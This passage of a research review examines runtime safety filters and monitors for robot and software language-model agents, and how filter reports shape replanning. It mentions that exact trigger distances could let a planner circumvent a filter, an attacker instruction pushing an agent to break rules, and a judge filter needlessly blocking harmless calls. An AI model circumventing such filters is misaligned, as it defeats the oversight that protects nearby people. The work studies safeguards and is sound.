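After training on varied demonstrations, π0.5 still needed the filter to avoid every collision. When Huang and colleagues switched the filter off, π0.5 avoided collisions in 80% of sponge trials after training on varied paths and in 65% after training on avoidance. With unfamiliar obstacles, the rates were 50% and 35%. With the filter on, the rate was 100% in all four cases.

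### Braking along the planned path

A filter can also reduce the shift by choosing its corrections differently. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) presents PACS, a path-consistent predictive filter that keeps the arm on its planned path and only slows or stops it, with braking along that path as the fallback. PACS turns each chunk into a timed trajectory and checks it up to a thousand times a second, assuming that a person nearby may move at any speed up to a set maximum. The policy receives images and joint angles but no speeds, so slowing down does not by itself make its input unfamiliar.

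In one test, a real arm put red blocks into a box while a person took green ones from the same table. It succeeded in 80% of 30 trials with PACS and in 43% with a CBF filter, which often pushed the arm out of the region the demonstrations covered. In three simulated tasks with a moving ball on the table, the average success rate was 4% with the CBF filter and 69% with the version of PACS that allows no contact. The same software with braking switched off reached 70%, so braking lowered the success rate by about one percentage point.

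PACS can only brake the arm, so it depends on the obstacle moving away. In the sorting task, the person picks up a block and withdraws, and the arm continues. The obstacles in the sponge and drawer tasks don't move, so an arm using PACS would stop in front of them and deadlock. Römer and colleagues leave static obstacles to future work.

### Adding a route inside the filter

To get past a static obstacle, the robot has to leave its planned path. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* adds a detour to the filter's own calculation. The filter adds up the moves in the VLA's current chunk to predict where the gripper will go. If that path runs into the obstacle's ellipsoid, the filter lays out one route to the left and one to the right. Each has a waypoint for entering the detour, one for leaving it and one for rejoining the original path. The filter prefers routes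 that keep well clear of the obstacle and make progress, and marks them down for length and for straying from the VLA's path. It then solves a modified quadratic program, which in simplified form is

> choose u to minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² + λ‖u − u_route‖²
> subject to the same CBF constraint as before

where u_route points to the next waypoint and λ sets how strongly the route pulls. Suppose the robot is touching a flat wall, the nominal command is (4, 0), straight into it, and the route command is (0, 4), along it. An ordinary CBF filter sends (0, 0). With λ = 1, the modified one sends (0, 2), and the robot starts to move round.

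On SafeLIBERO, with π0.5 as the VLA, this raised safe success from 47.19% with AEGIS to 49.69%. The test used ten episodes per task, and the percentages are consistent with 320 episodes per method, so the gain is from 151 safe successes to 159. Chance could easily produce a difference of eight. The gain was also uneven, with 11 more safe successes in one of the four suites, five fewer in another and one more in each of the other two.

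The robot still hit something in 31% of episodes, although the CBF constraint was never relaxed. The constraint keeps two ellipsoids apart, and the weaknesses that Hu and colleagues found in AEGIS probably apply here too. If the filter has misjudged where the obstacle is, a better route does not help, and a detour around the misplaced ellipsoid can even lead into the real object.

*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) applies the constraint earlier, while the VLA is still generating its actions. In SafeLIBERO's Object suite, the arm avoided collisions in 84% of episodes, compared with 75% for AEGIS, and completed 86% of tasks, compared with 80%. But its episodes averaged 306 steps, while Hu and colleagues stopped theirs at 300, so the extra time may account for some of the additional completed tasks.

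A filter that selects the nearest safe command does not check whether the VLA can continue from where that command leads. Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, define a safe dead end as an action that passes the immediate safety check but leaves the policy with zero probability of completing the task safely, even though another controller might still complete it from the same position. When an alarm flags the VLA's choice, their method selects whichever of the VLA's own likely actions has the best estimated prospects. In six simulated settings, it reduced accumulated safety costs by 1.9% to 57.5%, while task success stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the unmodified VLA's. The method lowers risk but does not guarantee safety, and it misses any dead end that doesn't trigger the alarm.

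### When the record lists the wrong action

A language-model planner that sits above the motion layer depends less on familiar camera angles, but its record can include commands that a filter kept from reaching the motors. For example, if the planner orders the arm to move a cup 20 centimetres to the left and the filter cuts the move to 5, the planner bases its next steps on a cup position that is off by 15 centimetres.

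*LogLook* (Jiang, Tong and Bing, 2026) compared two ways of keeping records for a simulated arm with GPT-6 Astra as the planner and no safety filter. In both versions, the model kept its own notes and rewrote them at every step. In one, the system also kept a log. It listed each command with the gripper's height and finger opening measured afterwards, or marked the command as not executed if the motion planner had rejected it. Both versions completed just over 90% of 256 episodes. Excluding motion planner failures, however, the version with only notes failed 12 episodes and the version with the log failed four. In five episodes, the model with only notes left a completed repetition out of its count and did one too many.

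A log like this would show a blocked command if the filter reported the block. A changed command is harder to spot because the log entry would contain the original command and the two measurements, and a sideways correction might not affect either measurement.

Researchers who train policies by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, have to decide what to record when a filter is running. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends logging both the executed action and the intervention, because otherwise the program learns from an action that never happened. But when the filter intervenes, the executed action does not come from the policy, and Krasowski and colleagues point out that such actions are a poor fit for algorithms designed to learn only from the policy's own choices.

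Even an accurate log of executed actions doesn't show how unsafe the proposed actions were. The filter turns many different unsafe commands into the same safe one, so a command slightly over the limit earns the same reward as one far over it. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. A common remedy is to subtract a penalty that grows with the size of the correction, which in effect reports the intervention to the policy as a number during training.

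*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a system for software agents that rewrites an agent's action and returns the new version as if the agent had proposed it. On a robot, the planner's record would then accurately list a five-centimetre move but contain no mention of the filter, so the planner would have no reason to order anything different next time.

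Neither training on varied paths nor repairing commands inside the filter changes the planner's record. These methods can still be enough when the robot can complete the planner's step by going around the obstacle or waiting for it to move. They cannot help when the step requires entering the protected space, as in the hardest *GPTAlly* task. The planner then has to change the step or ask for help, and it can do this sensibly only if it has information about why the arm stopped. According to *Agentic AI for Robot Control* (2026), a language model may invent a plausible but wrong cause if it receives no explicit status message.

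## What the filter reports and how the planner replans

A safety filter already has most of the information that a useful status message needs. At each intervention, it has the nominal command, the command it sent instead, the constraint that required the change and the robot's state at that moment. Passing this on to a language model takes a loop of seven steps:

1. The planner proposes a step, such as "go to the end of the corridor", and the controller turns it into nominal commands.
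2. The filter checks each nominal command.
3. If the command is safe, the motors execute it. Otherwise, the filter intervenes and logs both commands, the constraint and the time.
4. A monitoring program summarises the log and determines when the planner needs a report.
5. The monitor adds the report to the planner's next prompt, along with the goal, a new camera image and a list of the steps already completed.
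6. The planner replans. It outputs a new step, or it stops and asks for help.
7. The filter checks the new commands exactly as it checked the old ones, and the loop repeats.

Because of step 7, a report cannot weaken the filter's guarantee.

Some systems check each whole plan once, before the robot moves, so the loop can run at the planner's speed. A filter on motor commands runs while the robot is moving and cannot wait for the planner.

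### When to call the planner

Naouali and colleagues measured a median of 18.8 seconds for one replan, during which a filter running at 1 kHz would make about 18,800 decisions. The mean was 25.9 seconds, so some replans took much longer. Their system has no safety filter and calls the model once every 50 control steps, or about ten times per attempt at a task. A shorter interval would catch failures sooner but need more calls, and they did not test other intervals.

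Replanning raised the share of 57 simulated tasks that the system completed to 35.1%, from 3.5% when the model wrote the control program only once. But a single replan was often not enough. The arm missed a grasp in 55 attempts and later picked up the object in 15 of them, after a median of three replans, or about a minute of model time.

On a robot with a filter, the monitor can call the planner when the filter's activity suggests that the plan is failing. Suppose the corridor robot starts three metres from a person who is standing still, the controller keeps commanding 0.8 metres per second, and the filter uses the same rule as before, u ≤ h. The filter changes nothing for the first 2.1 seconds and then slows the robot more and more. Three possible triggers fire at different points:

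| Trigger | Time since start (s) | Gap to the person (m) | Speed after the filter (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First changed command | 2.1 | 1.30 | 0.80 |
| Every command changed for 2 seconds | 4.1 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Under 5 cm of progress in 3 seconds, with the filter active | 7.8 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Reporting the first command that the filter changes gives the planner the earliest warning, but the filter has barely slowed the robot by then, and the person may step aside before the model answers. An unnecessary call to the model can also do harm, as *WayFinder* showed. Reporting the first change suits a shield better, because a robot whose discrete action has been blocked has nothing to do until the planner chooses another.

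Waiting for two seconds of sustained correction before raising an alarm prevents false alarms from brief slowdowns, but not when the robot is successfully sliding round an obstacle. It can also miss a real problem if the safety filter keeps switching on and off, because each gap restarts the two-second count. Measuring the share of commands corrected over a few seconds avoids such misses.

Lost progress is the most reliable sign of a deadlock but also the slowest. If replanning takes the median time, the new plan would arrive 26.6 seconds after the start, compared with 20.9 seconds for the earliest trigger. That 5.7-second delay is modest if the robot can safely stand still. A progress test also misses corrections that don't hold the robot up, such as a filter shortening a cup's move from 20 centimetres to five. To catch those, the monitor has to compare the commanded result with the actual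 one at the end of each step.

By the time the progress trigger fires, a 1 kHz filter has changed about 5,700 commands, all because of one person. The monitor can merge these changes into a single record: for 5.7 seconds, the clearance rule for one person limited forward motion, and the robot moved 0.8 metres while the controller commanded 4.6. But if the filter alternates between a person on the left and a wall on the right, a record of only the latest constraint omits one of the obstacles, and the planner may choose a route towards it. Each constraint therefore needs its own record. Each record also needs a timestamp, because the person may have left before the planner answers. The monitor can check whether the constraint is still active before the robot follows the new plan.

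Some problems need not reach the language model. *CoPAL* (Joublin, Ceravola and colleagues, 2023) divided a robot's planning errors into those that a simple program could fix and those that needed a new plan. If the plan was to put down a bottle the robot wasn't holding, a rule-based layer added the missing step of picking it up. If the bottle was out of reach, the error went to GPT-4. A new high-level plan took two GPT-4 calls, averaging about 31 seconds in total, while the rule-based layer was roughly 10 to 100 times faster. Similarly, when a filter briefly slows the robot near a passer-by, the lower layers resolve the problem by themselves.

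### Six messages about one intervention

The monitor also has to determine what to put in the report. Here are six possible messages for the corridor robot after it has stopped half a metre from the person, in order from the least guidance to the most:

| Content | Message | What the planner can infer | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare denial | "Not completed: go to the end of the corridor." | The step failed. | Whether the cause is a person, a locked door or a stuck wheel, and whether to try again |
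| Violated rule | "Stopped by rule: keep at least 0.5 m from people." | The filter intervened, and a person is nearby. | Where the person is, and whether the robot approached them or they approached the robot |
| Trace | "0 s: gap 1.30 m, commanded 0.80 m/s, executed 0.80. 2 s: gap 0.61 m, commanded 0.80, executed 0.11. 5.7 s: gap 0.50 m, commanded 0.80, executed 0.00. Person's speed: 0." | The robot drove up to a person who was standing still, and repeating the command will not help. | Whether there is room to pass, and how long the person will stay |
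| Plain-language reason | "A person is standing in the corridor. The robot stopped because driving on could hurt them." | The danger is to the person, so the new plan has to keep them safe. | Whether there is another route, and whether the explanation is correct |
| Permitted next steps | "Permitted now: wait, ask the person to move, reverse, return to reception." | The filter will accept any of these. | Why other options are missing, and which of these suits the task best |
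| Ready-made repair | "New plan: wait 30 seconds. If the corridor is clear, continue. Otherwise, take the north corridor." | What to do next | Why the old plan failed, so the planner may make the same mistake in the next corridor |

A monitor can combine these contents, or it can simply order the planner to stop. More detail is not always safer. The trace gives the exact distance at which the filter acts, while the plain-language reason describes the harm the filter is meant to prevent. A planner needs the description of the harm to replan cautiously, but the trigger distance alone may be enough for it to circumvent the filter.

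Joublin and colleagues compared three of these levels. Their robot mixed cocktails in simulation, and its error messages contained what had failed, what had failed and why, or what had failed, why, and a suggested fix. They ran ten recipes ten times in each of six configurations. GPT-4 needed fewer new plans when the messages contained more information. Without replanning, 5.7% of plans were executable. With the rule-based layer on and reasons in the messages, every plan became executable within the limit of five replans.

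These errors concerned what the robot could do, such as reaching a bottle or pouring into a full glass, and the suggested fixes all helped it finish the drink. The experiment shows that a language model uses a reason well when the reason helps with the task, but not whether a reason makes the model more careful when caution conflicts with the task.

### Rules, reasons and traces

The best-known early system for safety rules is the "safety chip" that Du and Chan cite. In *Plug in the Safety Chip*, Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023) argue that blocking an action without explanation gives the language model no new information, so its probabilities for the next action stay the same and it is likely to choose something similar again. Adding the reason to the prompt changes those probabilities.

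In their system, a person writes the rules in English, a language model translates them into temporal logic, and an expert checks the translation. Software then compiles the formulas into an automaton, a network of states that records which rules have been triggered so far. An action passes only if the automaton can still reach a state in which every rule is satisfied. If an action fails, GPT-4 receives the rules in English, the rejected action and the conditions that the action would change, and writes a short explanation for the planner. The automaton alone determines whether an action violates the rules, so a mistake by GPT-4 can affect the explanation but not the check.

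In one example, a robot has to deliver a book to a bookshelf under ten rules. It first heads for the bedside table, and the filter's message cites a rule that it must visit the bookshelf before the table. The robot complies, then tries to pick up the book before turning on the coffee machine, which breaks another rule. After a second message, it goes to the coffee machine first. It then puts the book on the shelf and tries to finish, but a third message lists two errands that the rules still require.

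Yang and colleagues tested the system on 20 simulated household tasks with up to five rules each. With expert-checked formulas, it never broke a rule and completed 98% of tasks. When GPT-4 had the rules in its prompt but no automaton to check its actions, it completed nearly all the tasks but obeyed every rule in only 54% to 62% of runs. On a real Spot robot dog with up to ten rules, both versions completed 98% of runs, but the one without the automaton obeyed every rule in only 34% of them, and in none of the runs with more than five rules. A current model would probably keep track of ten rules better.

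The automaton alone produces the perfect safety score, so the messages can affect only how often the robot completes its task. Yang and colleagues did not test a version that blocked actions without explaining why, so their results don't show how much the explanations helped. In three further tests where the rules contradicted the task, the full system gave up without breaking a rule, while two planners without the automaton continued and broke rules.

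A useful explanation also depends on the rule having been translated correctly into a formula. When no expert had checked the translations, the robot completed only 76% of the simpler navigation tasks and obeyed the intended rules in 84%. A mistranslated formula can block a harmless action, and GPT-4 would then explain that block as fluently as it explains a correct one.

Many of these rules, such as visiting the living room before the bathroom, do not guard against any hazard. A robot that visits the rooms in that order has fully complied, so it cannot satisfy the rule and still leave someone in danger. Results on such rules cannot show whether a planner avoids hazards or only avoids triggering the filter.

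A reason for the rejection may not be enough if the planner cannot see how its plan leads to the violation. *Logic-Based Verification of Task Allocation for LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Manufacturing Systems* (Lim, Tavakkoli Anbarani et al., 2026) addresses this with a witness trace, a sequence of events in which the plan breaks the rule. In this system, a language model assigns assembly tasks to several robot arms. The plan fixes the order of some tasks and leaves the rest open, so two arms may work at the same time. A plan can therefore look safe when read from top to bottom and still allow an unsafe order. The verifier searches the orders the plan permits, checks the safety rules along each one, and rejects the plan if any order breaks a rule.

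In one example, a rule requires the task MCP_MOVE to occur before SG_MOVE, but the plan requires only that the arm pick up the SG part before moving it. In the trace, SG_MOVE starts before MCP_MOVE has taken place, so a natural repair is to add MCP_MOVE to the list of tasks that must come before SG_MOVE. The planner receives the unsafe plan, the rule, the trace, the available robots and locations, and an answer format that includes a reason for each change.

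Lim and colleagues use a language model for the repair because a violation usually has several possible fixes, and the best one depends on which machines are free and how far the work has progressed. In their case study of multi-robot assembly, the system turned unsafe plans into safe ones before any robot moved. They limit the number of attempts because they have no proof that the loop will reach a safe plan. They also assume that the factory can make every requested product safely, so their planner is never given a task it should refuse. The difference between cautious replanning and circumvention matters most for such tasks.

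### Permitted next steps and repairs

The best evidence on listing permitted next steps comes from software agents, which are language models that call programs such as a booking system. In *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes a branching plan before acting, and a theorem prover checks the plan against the company's rules. If the prover finds a fault, the agent revises the plan, up to a fixed number of times. During the task, a monitor checks every call and blocks any that would break a rule, whether or not the plan passed in full.

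The agent sees the plan as a worklist that shrinks as results come in. For instance, an airline may allow cancellation only within 24 hours of booking. When the agent looks up a booking and finds it is 26 hours old, the cancellation branch disappears, leaving only the step that refuses the request. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent can look for an alternative in the worklist. If there is none, it works out its next step from the plan and the reason for the block.

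On 207 tasks with four language models, the agents never broke a rule, while the comparison systems followed the rules in at most 93% of cases. Task success averaged 1.7 times that of the best comparison system. The worklist guides the agent throughout the task, not only after a block, so this gain can't be attributed to the message alone. Robot planners could copy the way the design treats refusing the request as a proper ending to the plan. The corridor robot's worklist would then end either with the parcel delivered or with the robot back at reception. Checking such a plan in advance is harder for a robot, because a person in a corridor is less predictable than a booking system.

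A system can also keep most of the old plan and replace only the part that failed. *SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) does this for simulated household robots. A language model divides the task into two to five sub-goals and writes the steps for each. A program of about 250 lines then checks whether each step is possible at that point in the plan. For example, if a step is to take a potato out of a fridge that is still closed, the program returns a short coded reason for the failure, and the model rewrites the rest of that sub-goal. The program checks a plan in 0.008 milliseconds, so it adds almost nothing to the planning time.

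When Bui and colleagues introduced failures partway through a task, their system recovered as reliably as planners that rewrote the whole remaining plan, but with 2.4 to 3.3 times fewer model calls. If each call takes as long as Naouali and colleagues measured, this could save minutes. Used on its own as a check before execution, the program raised the share of steps that succeeded by up to 11 percentage points for a planner with no other checks. It added only two points for Bui and colleagues' own planner, which already used the program while planning.

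The program is described as a safety monitor, but its rules check only whether a step is possible, not whether it is harmful. It would let the robot put a hot pan on a child's chair as long as the robot was holding the pan and standing at the chair. Rewriting only one sub-goal also works only if the other sub-goals still make sense. If every route to the far end of the corridor is closed, rewriting "go to the end of the corridor" will not help, and the planner has to reconsider the delivery itself.

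In *SAGE*, the language model still has to devise the repair. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies of language-model agents and found only one system, Agent-C, that supplied a compliant alternative when it detected a violation, and it replaced only one action at a time. The others blocked the action or abandoned the task. Agent-C works with software agents and steers the model towards a permitted call while the model is still writing it. With GPT-5, this raised the share of rule-abiding runs from 83.7% to 100% and task success from 66.1% to 70.6%. *SOTERIA*, which appeared after the review's search ended in May 2026, goes further because its worklist can cover all the remaining steps, but the agent has to prepare them before the task begins.

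Dantas and colleagues also suggest why blocking without an alternative might make later errors worse. A model rarely encounters a refusal in the middle of a task during training, so a history that contains one is unfamiliar, and the model's next choice may be poorer. That choice can lead to another block and an even less familiar history. The same mechanism causes trouble for a VLA when a filter pushes the arm to an unusual height. They present their explanation for the worsening errors as a hypothesis, and none of the studies they reviewed tests it.

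### What barrier filters report to the planner

The systems above check discrete steps. Two robot systems combine a language-model planner with a barrier-based filter on motion, but their papers describe no report from the filter to the planner.

*Safety Aware Task Planning via Large Language Models in Robotics* (Khan, Andrev and colleagues, 2025) presents SAFER, in which one language model plans and another comments on the plan's safety. The second model also writes constraints such as "stay away from users", which a program converts into control barrier functions (CBFs) for the filter. A feedback module tells the planner whether each action succeeded or failed and suggests corrections. The paper's examples of failures are a misaligned grasp and a drone with an obstructed flight path. The paper doesn't describe any message that identifies which CBF intervened or how much it changed a command.

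In a demonstration with two real arms, a person approached while one arm was reaching for a spray can. The arm moved back and later picked up the can without a new plan. If the person had stayed, the planner would probably have received a report that the action had failed, and the feedback module would have had to infer the cause.

SAFER reduced safety violations in plans by 47% with GPT-4o. SAFER with DeepSeek-R1 had 77.5% fewer violations than GPT-4o without SAFER, but that comparison also changes the planning model. In both cases, a language model counted the violations in the written plans, so the figures measure the effect of the safety comments made before execution, not the effect of the filter.

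Kulkarni and colleagues also describe no report to the language model when their system moves a waypoint or stops the robot. They acknowledge that the system cannot correct a goal that is wrong or out of reach. Only the planner could do that, and it has no direct information that the goal is the problem. Their software already detects when a waypoint is too close to an obstacle and when no candidate motion passes the barrier test, so it could report either event in the planner's prompt.

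### Putting a barrier value into words

A CBF filter works with numbers, so the monitor needs a template or a second language model to turn them into a sentence. This is easy when h is a distance. If h for the person is 0.003 and the constraint is active, the message can be "The robot is 3 mm from the half-metre limit around a person."

The same template can mislead when h includes more than distance. Suppose a heavier robot can brake at no more than 0.75 m/s², and h is the gap to the person minus half a metre minus the stopping distance, v²/1.5. At 1.5 metres per second, the stopping distance is 1.5 metres, so h reaches zero while the robot is still two metres away. The message "too close to a person" might lead the planner to give up on the corridor. The problem is speed, and "too fast at this distance from a person" would lead the planner to slow down instead.

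A message can also misstate who caused an intervention. When the person in the corridor walks towards the robot at half a metre per second, the filter makes the robot back away once the gap is less than a metre. The message "The robot came too close to a person" would be false if the robot had been standing still, and it might lead the planner to discard a good route. The monitor needs to include the speeds of both the robot and the person in its message.

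A quadratic program with no solution is harder to describe, because the solver reports only that no command satisfies every constraint. When the same approaching person is 80 centimetres away, the robot has to back away at 0.2 metres per second or more. If there is also a trolley behind the robot, ten centimetres beyond the clearance the robot must keep from it, the same choice of α limits reversing to 0.1 metres per second, so no speed satisfies both constraints. If the message mentions only the person, the planner will probably tell the robot to reverse, which the trolley prevents.

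The monitor can find the conflict by removing one constraint at a time and solving the problem again. Here, removing either constraint makes the problem solvable, so both belong in the message: "A person is approaching, and a trolley behind the robot prevents it from backing away fast enough." A collision is not certain, because the constraints only limit how fast each margin may shrink, and both margins are still positive, at 30 and 10 centimetres. The message "Collision unavoidable" would be wrong, and it might lead the planner to do something drastic when asking the person to stop would be enough.

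Kulkarni and colleagues' system samples 200 candidate motions at a time instead of solving a quadratic program. It predicts each motion 2.5 seconds ahead and rejects any that fails the barrier test at even one of its 50 steps. If all of them fail, the robot stops. "The robot found no safe motion towards this waypoint" is an accurate report, and it gives the planner a reason to try another waypoint before abandoning the route. "There is no safe way forward" would overstate the result, because a safe motion may exist that the software did not sample.

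## Whether feedback reduces repeated unsafe proposals

An explanation from the filter helps only if it changes what the planner proposes next. Few robot studies have tested this directly by running the same planner with and without explanations. *SafeTap* (Rodríguez and Sánchez, 2026) comes closest, using a simulated four-legged robot.

### A walking robot whose planner reads explanations

Three instances of Claude Sonnet 4.5, each with a different prompt, control the robot together with a shield. The planner writes an instruction such as "Climb the slope cautiously." A translator turns it into a 17-bit command that sets which feet touch the ground, the gait, a speed level from 0 to 15, and whether the robot turns, crouches or jumps. The shield checks the command against readings of the terrain, slope, obstacles, wind, battery and any outside disturbance, and replaces the command if it would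 break a rule. An explainer then receives the instruction, the original and replacement commands, the rule and the relevant readings, and writes a short explanation for the planner.

The rules are in temporal logic. One of them is

> □(terrain = slippery → speed ≤ 3)

where □ means "at every step" and the arrow means "if the left side is true, the right side must be too". Other rules forbid galloping on steep slopes and jumping on a low battery. Some apply across several steps. For example, after a speed above 10, the robot must slow to 5 or less. The planner never receives the formal rules, so it learns about them mainly from the explanations.

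Rodríguez and Sánchez tested four versions of the robot, which differ in stability, top speed and permitted gait changes. In the first experiment, each version completed 120 runs of 1,000 control steps (20 seconds) each, with the shield off. In the second, they used runs ten times as long and counted how often the planner repeated an unsafe proposal.

| Robot | Violations, no feedback | Violations, with feedback | Repeated proposals, no feedback | Repeated proposals, with feedback |
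|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light indoor | 97 | 63 | 29 | 11 |
| Standard research | 118 | 74 | 37 | 15 |
| Heavy payload | 151 | 98 | 44 | 19 |
| Rough terrain | 194 | 121 | 58 | 24 |
| Total | 560 | 356 | 168 | 69 |

Explanations reduced violations by 36% and repeated unsafe proposals by 59%, from an average of 42 per robot to 17. When the shield was on, there were no violations with or without explanations. In the complete system, feedback therefore helps by leaving the shield less to correct.

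Repeated unsafe proposals fell by between 57% and 62% on every robot. Rodríguez and Sánchez take this consistency as a sign that the planner learned a general principle, such as slowing down on slippery ground. The results would be the same if the planner had become slower everywhere. They don't report the robots' speed on flat, dry ground, which would distinguish the two explanations.

### What the robot experiment leaves open

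The results do not show whether the robot still completed its task. A planner that kept the robot still for the rest of the run after its first explanation would score almost perfectly. The nearest figure comes from a separate test with odd commands such as "Show us how nervous you are", in which the shield lowered the average speed level from 10.95 to 7.08. That test did not compare runs with and without explanations.

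The results also don't show whether the new plans were less dangerous. In the test with odd commands, Rodríguez and Sánchez counted instability events, which are closer to the hazard than rule violations, but they report the count only for runs without the shield. Instability counts for the planner with and without explanations would have been more informative than the number of repeated proposals.

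Some of the counts are hard to interpret. The paper doesn't define a repeated proposal, or say what the explainer described when the shield was off and had corrected nothing. The shield may still have computed corrections without applying them. In the test with odd commands, the intervention rate averaged about 7%, which the paper describes as only slightly higher than with ordinary commands. If that is a share of control steps, a 10,000-step run should contain roughly 700 corrections. The runs in the second experiment averaged 5.2, so the two figures probably count different things.

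The experiment also compares sending an explanation with sending no message. A bare denial or a general reminder to walk carefully might have produced part of the improvement.

The translator took an average of 3.6 milliseconds per control step, well within the 20 that a 50 Hz loop allows. That cannot be the duration of a new call to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which runs on remote servers and normally takes a second or more to respond. The figure could be an average over many steps, since one 3.6-second call per 1,000-step run works out at 3.6 milliseconds per step, but the paper describes a new translation at every step. Reusing stored translations would also lower the average. The timings exclude the planner and the explainer.

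The simulated terrain changes about every 0.4 seconds. If the simulator pauses while the models run, each explanation reaches the planner while it is still true. On a real robot, the ground might change several times before the explanation that it was slippery reached the planner. By then, only a general lesson about slippery ground would still be useful.

Two other recent studies vary the feedback but do not settle whether it reduces repeated unsafe proposals. In *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026), language models plan for systems with several physical components. With detailed feedback, they succeeded in 76.4% to 87.9% of attempts, depending on the model. A version with simpler messages at the same points had the second-lowest success rate of all versions tested. The feedback in both versions came from checks on the plan before it ran, not from a filter acting during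 motion. *SafeInferCom* (2026), a study of robot task planning, includes a version without corrective feedback, but that version also cannot replan, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the feedback.

### Bare and explained denials for software agents

The clearest comparison of bare and explained denials comes from software agents. *LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) put a filter between language models and the programs they used to serve customers of a simulated shop, airline and phone company. The filter checks every call to those programs against 45 rules written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The agent received bare denials in one condition and, in the other, denials that included the broken rule and a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm an exchange.

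Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, each attempted 278 tasks once in each condition, for 1,390 episodes per condition.

| Measure | Bare denial | Explained denial |
|---|---|---|
| Calls checked | 12,273 | 11,462 |
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Distinct denied actions | 620 | 526 |
| Denials followed by the same call, denied again | 30% | 22% |
| Denied actions later carried out within the rules | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
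| Tasks completed | 68.9% | 70.9% |

Explanations reduced blocked calls by 27%. The agents also made fewer calls overall, so the blocked share fell less, from 8.0% to 6.3%. Almost half of the drop in blocked calls came from the 2-billion-parameter model, whose count fell from 271 to 144. The smallest model repeated a denied call 22% of the time with or without explanations.

An agent recovers when it meets the missing requirement and then carries out the action that the filter had denied. Recoveries were more common with explanations (p = 0.02) but remained rare. For about a fifth of the denials in the two conditions, the right response was to drop the action, because the agent had already completed it or the rules did not allow it. Most of the other denials called for a different program, an earlier step, different details in the call or the customer's approval.

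The evidence that explanations helped the agents finish their tasks is weaker. The two-point gain could be due to chance (p = 0.13). It amounts to about 28 more completed tasks, but there were only 14 more recoveries, so even if each of those turned a failure into a success, they would explain only half of the gain. The rest might come from agents wasting fewer turns on blocked calls, or from luck.

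Four of the five models completed more tasks with explanations, but the largest model's completion rate fell from 75.9% to 71.2%. The explanations probably did not cause this drop. Of the 43 tasks that this model completed only in the bare-denial condition, 35 involved no denial in the explanation condition, so the model had no explanation to read. Sankar and colleagues ran each task once per condition with a simulated customer whose replies varied, and the conversations often diverged before the filter intervened.

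They also had a language model judge whether the calls that ran broke the companies' written policies, which the 45 rules only partly cover. The judge flagged 5.6% of episodes with bare denials and 6.5% with explained ones, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.30). This is not clear evidence that explanations led agents to other kinds of violation. But the judge made mistakes, partly because it lacked some of the evidence the filter had, so a small increase could have gone unnoticed.

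### Denials that leave an agent stuck

Some agents stop making progress after a denial, which *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) calls stalling. The paper compares several filters for software agents that must follow a company manual. In one task, a user asks for a business-class seat on a 90-minute flight. The manual allows this only for an urgent reason, which the user hasn't given, so the agent should book economy. AgentSpec, a filter that blocks without suggesting an alternative, stopped the business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs. Five runs ended with no flight booked, although economy was available.

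Adding a reason does not always prevent stalling. DynaGuard, another filter in the comparison, uses a language model to judge each call and explain each block. In one flight-booking task, it blocked 50 calls in a row from Gemma 4, a small open model, because the agent had supposedly not asked the user for confirmation. The manual requires confirmation only for certain actions, and the blocked calls included harmless searches. The agent kept cycling through the same three calls. DynaGuard's judge receives only the calls that ran, so it had no record of the earlier blocks.

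Anand and colleagues' filter, also called MENTOR, names a permitted call in each denial. If an agent tries to book a train before checking the distance, the message cites the rule and gives the exact distance check to run first. They measured the chance that an agent completes a task within the rules five times out of five. For GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, MENTOR raised that chance in all four sets of tasks, by 3 to 27 percentage points compared with the same model without a filter. They did not test a version that gives the reason but no suggested call, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from the suggestion.

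MENTOR also blocks the agent from finishing while a required step is outstanding, until the agent reaches a preset number of calls. That suits a booking system, which usually has some permitted way to finish. On a robot, the same design would make the planner less likely to stop and ask for help.

### Why a lower count may not mean safer plans

Suppose the filter stops the delivery robot in front of the person in the corridor, the planner receives an explanation, and the filter does not intervene again. There are at least four ways this can happen:

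| Outcome | Example | Parcel delivered? | Person in danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer plan | The robot takes the north corridor. | Yes | No |
| Abandoned task | The robot returns to reception with the parcel. | No | No |
| Luck | The person walks away, and the planner repeats its old command. | Yes | Not this time |
| Undetected unsafe plan | The robot passes at the permitted distance, but a long box on top of it sticks out towards the person, and the filter has no model of the box. | Yes | Yes |

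The intervention count is the same in all four cases. A high count doesn't reliably indicate danger either. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation of a software agent that arranges medical evacuations. In half of the episodes, an attacker gave an instruction meant to make the agent break the rules. The filter refused an average of 2.4 calls per episode under attack and 4.6 per episode without an attack. Without the filter, the agent broke the rules in six of the 12 episodes under attack and one of the 12 others, so the more dangerous condition had fewer refusals. The exact figures are uncertain because the agent was a 3-billion-parameter model and each condition had only 12 episodes.

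In a second experiment, Kekatos and colleagues replaced the language model with a simple hand-written planner that reads the cause of each refusal. It tries the next medical facility if the destination is not allowed, and requests any missing approval before trying again. Over 400 episodes, the filter cut violations from 77% to zero. The planner then completed the task within the rules in 248 of the 308 episodes with a refusal, usually with two extra calls and one extra round of planning. A language model may interpret the same refusals less consistently, so this is better evidence about how useful the information is than about how language models use it.

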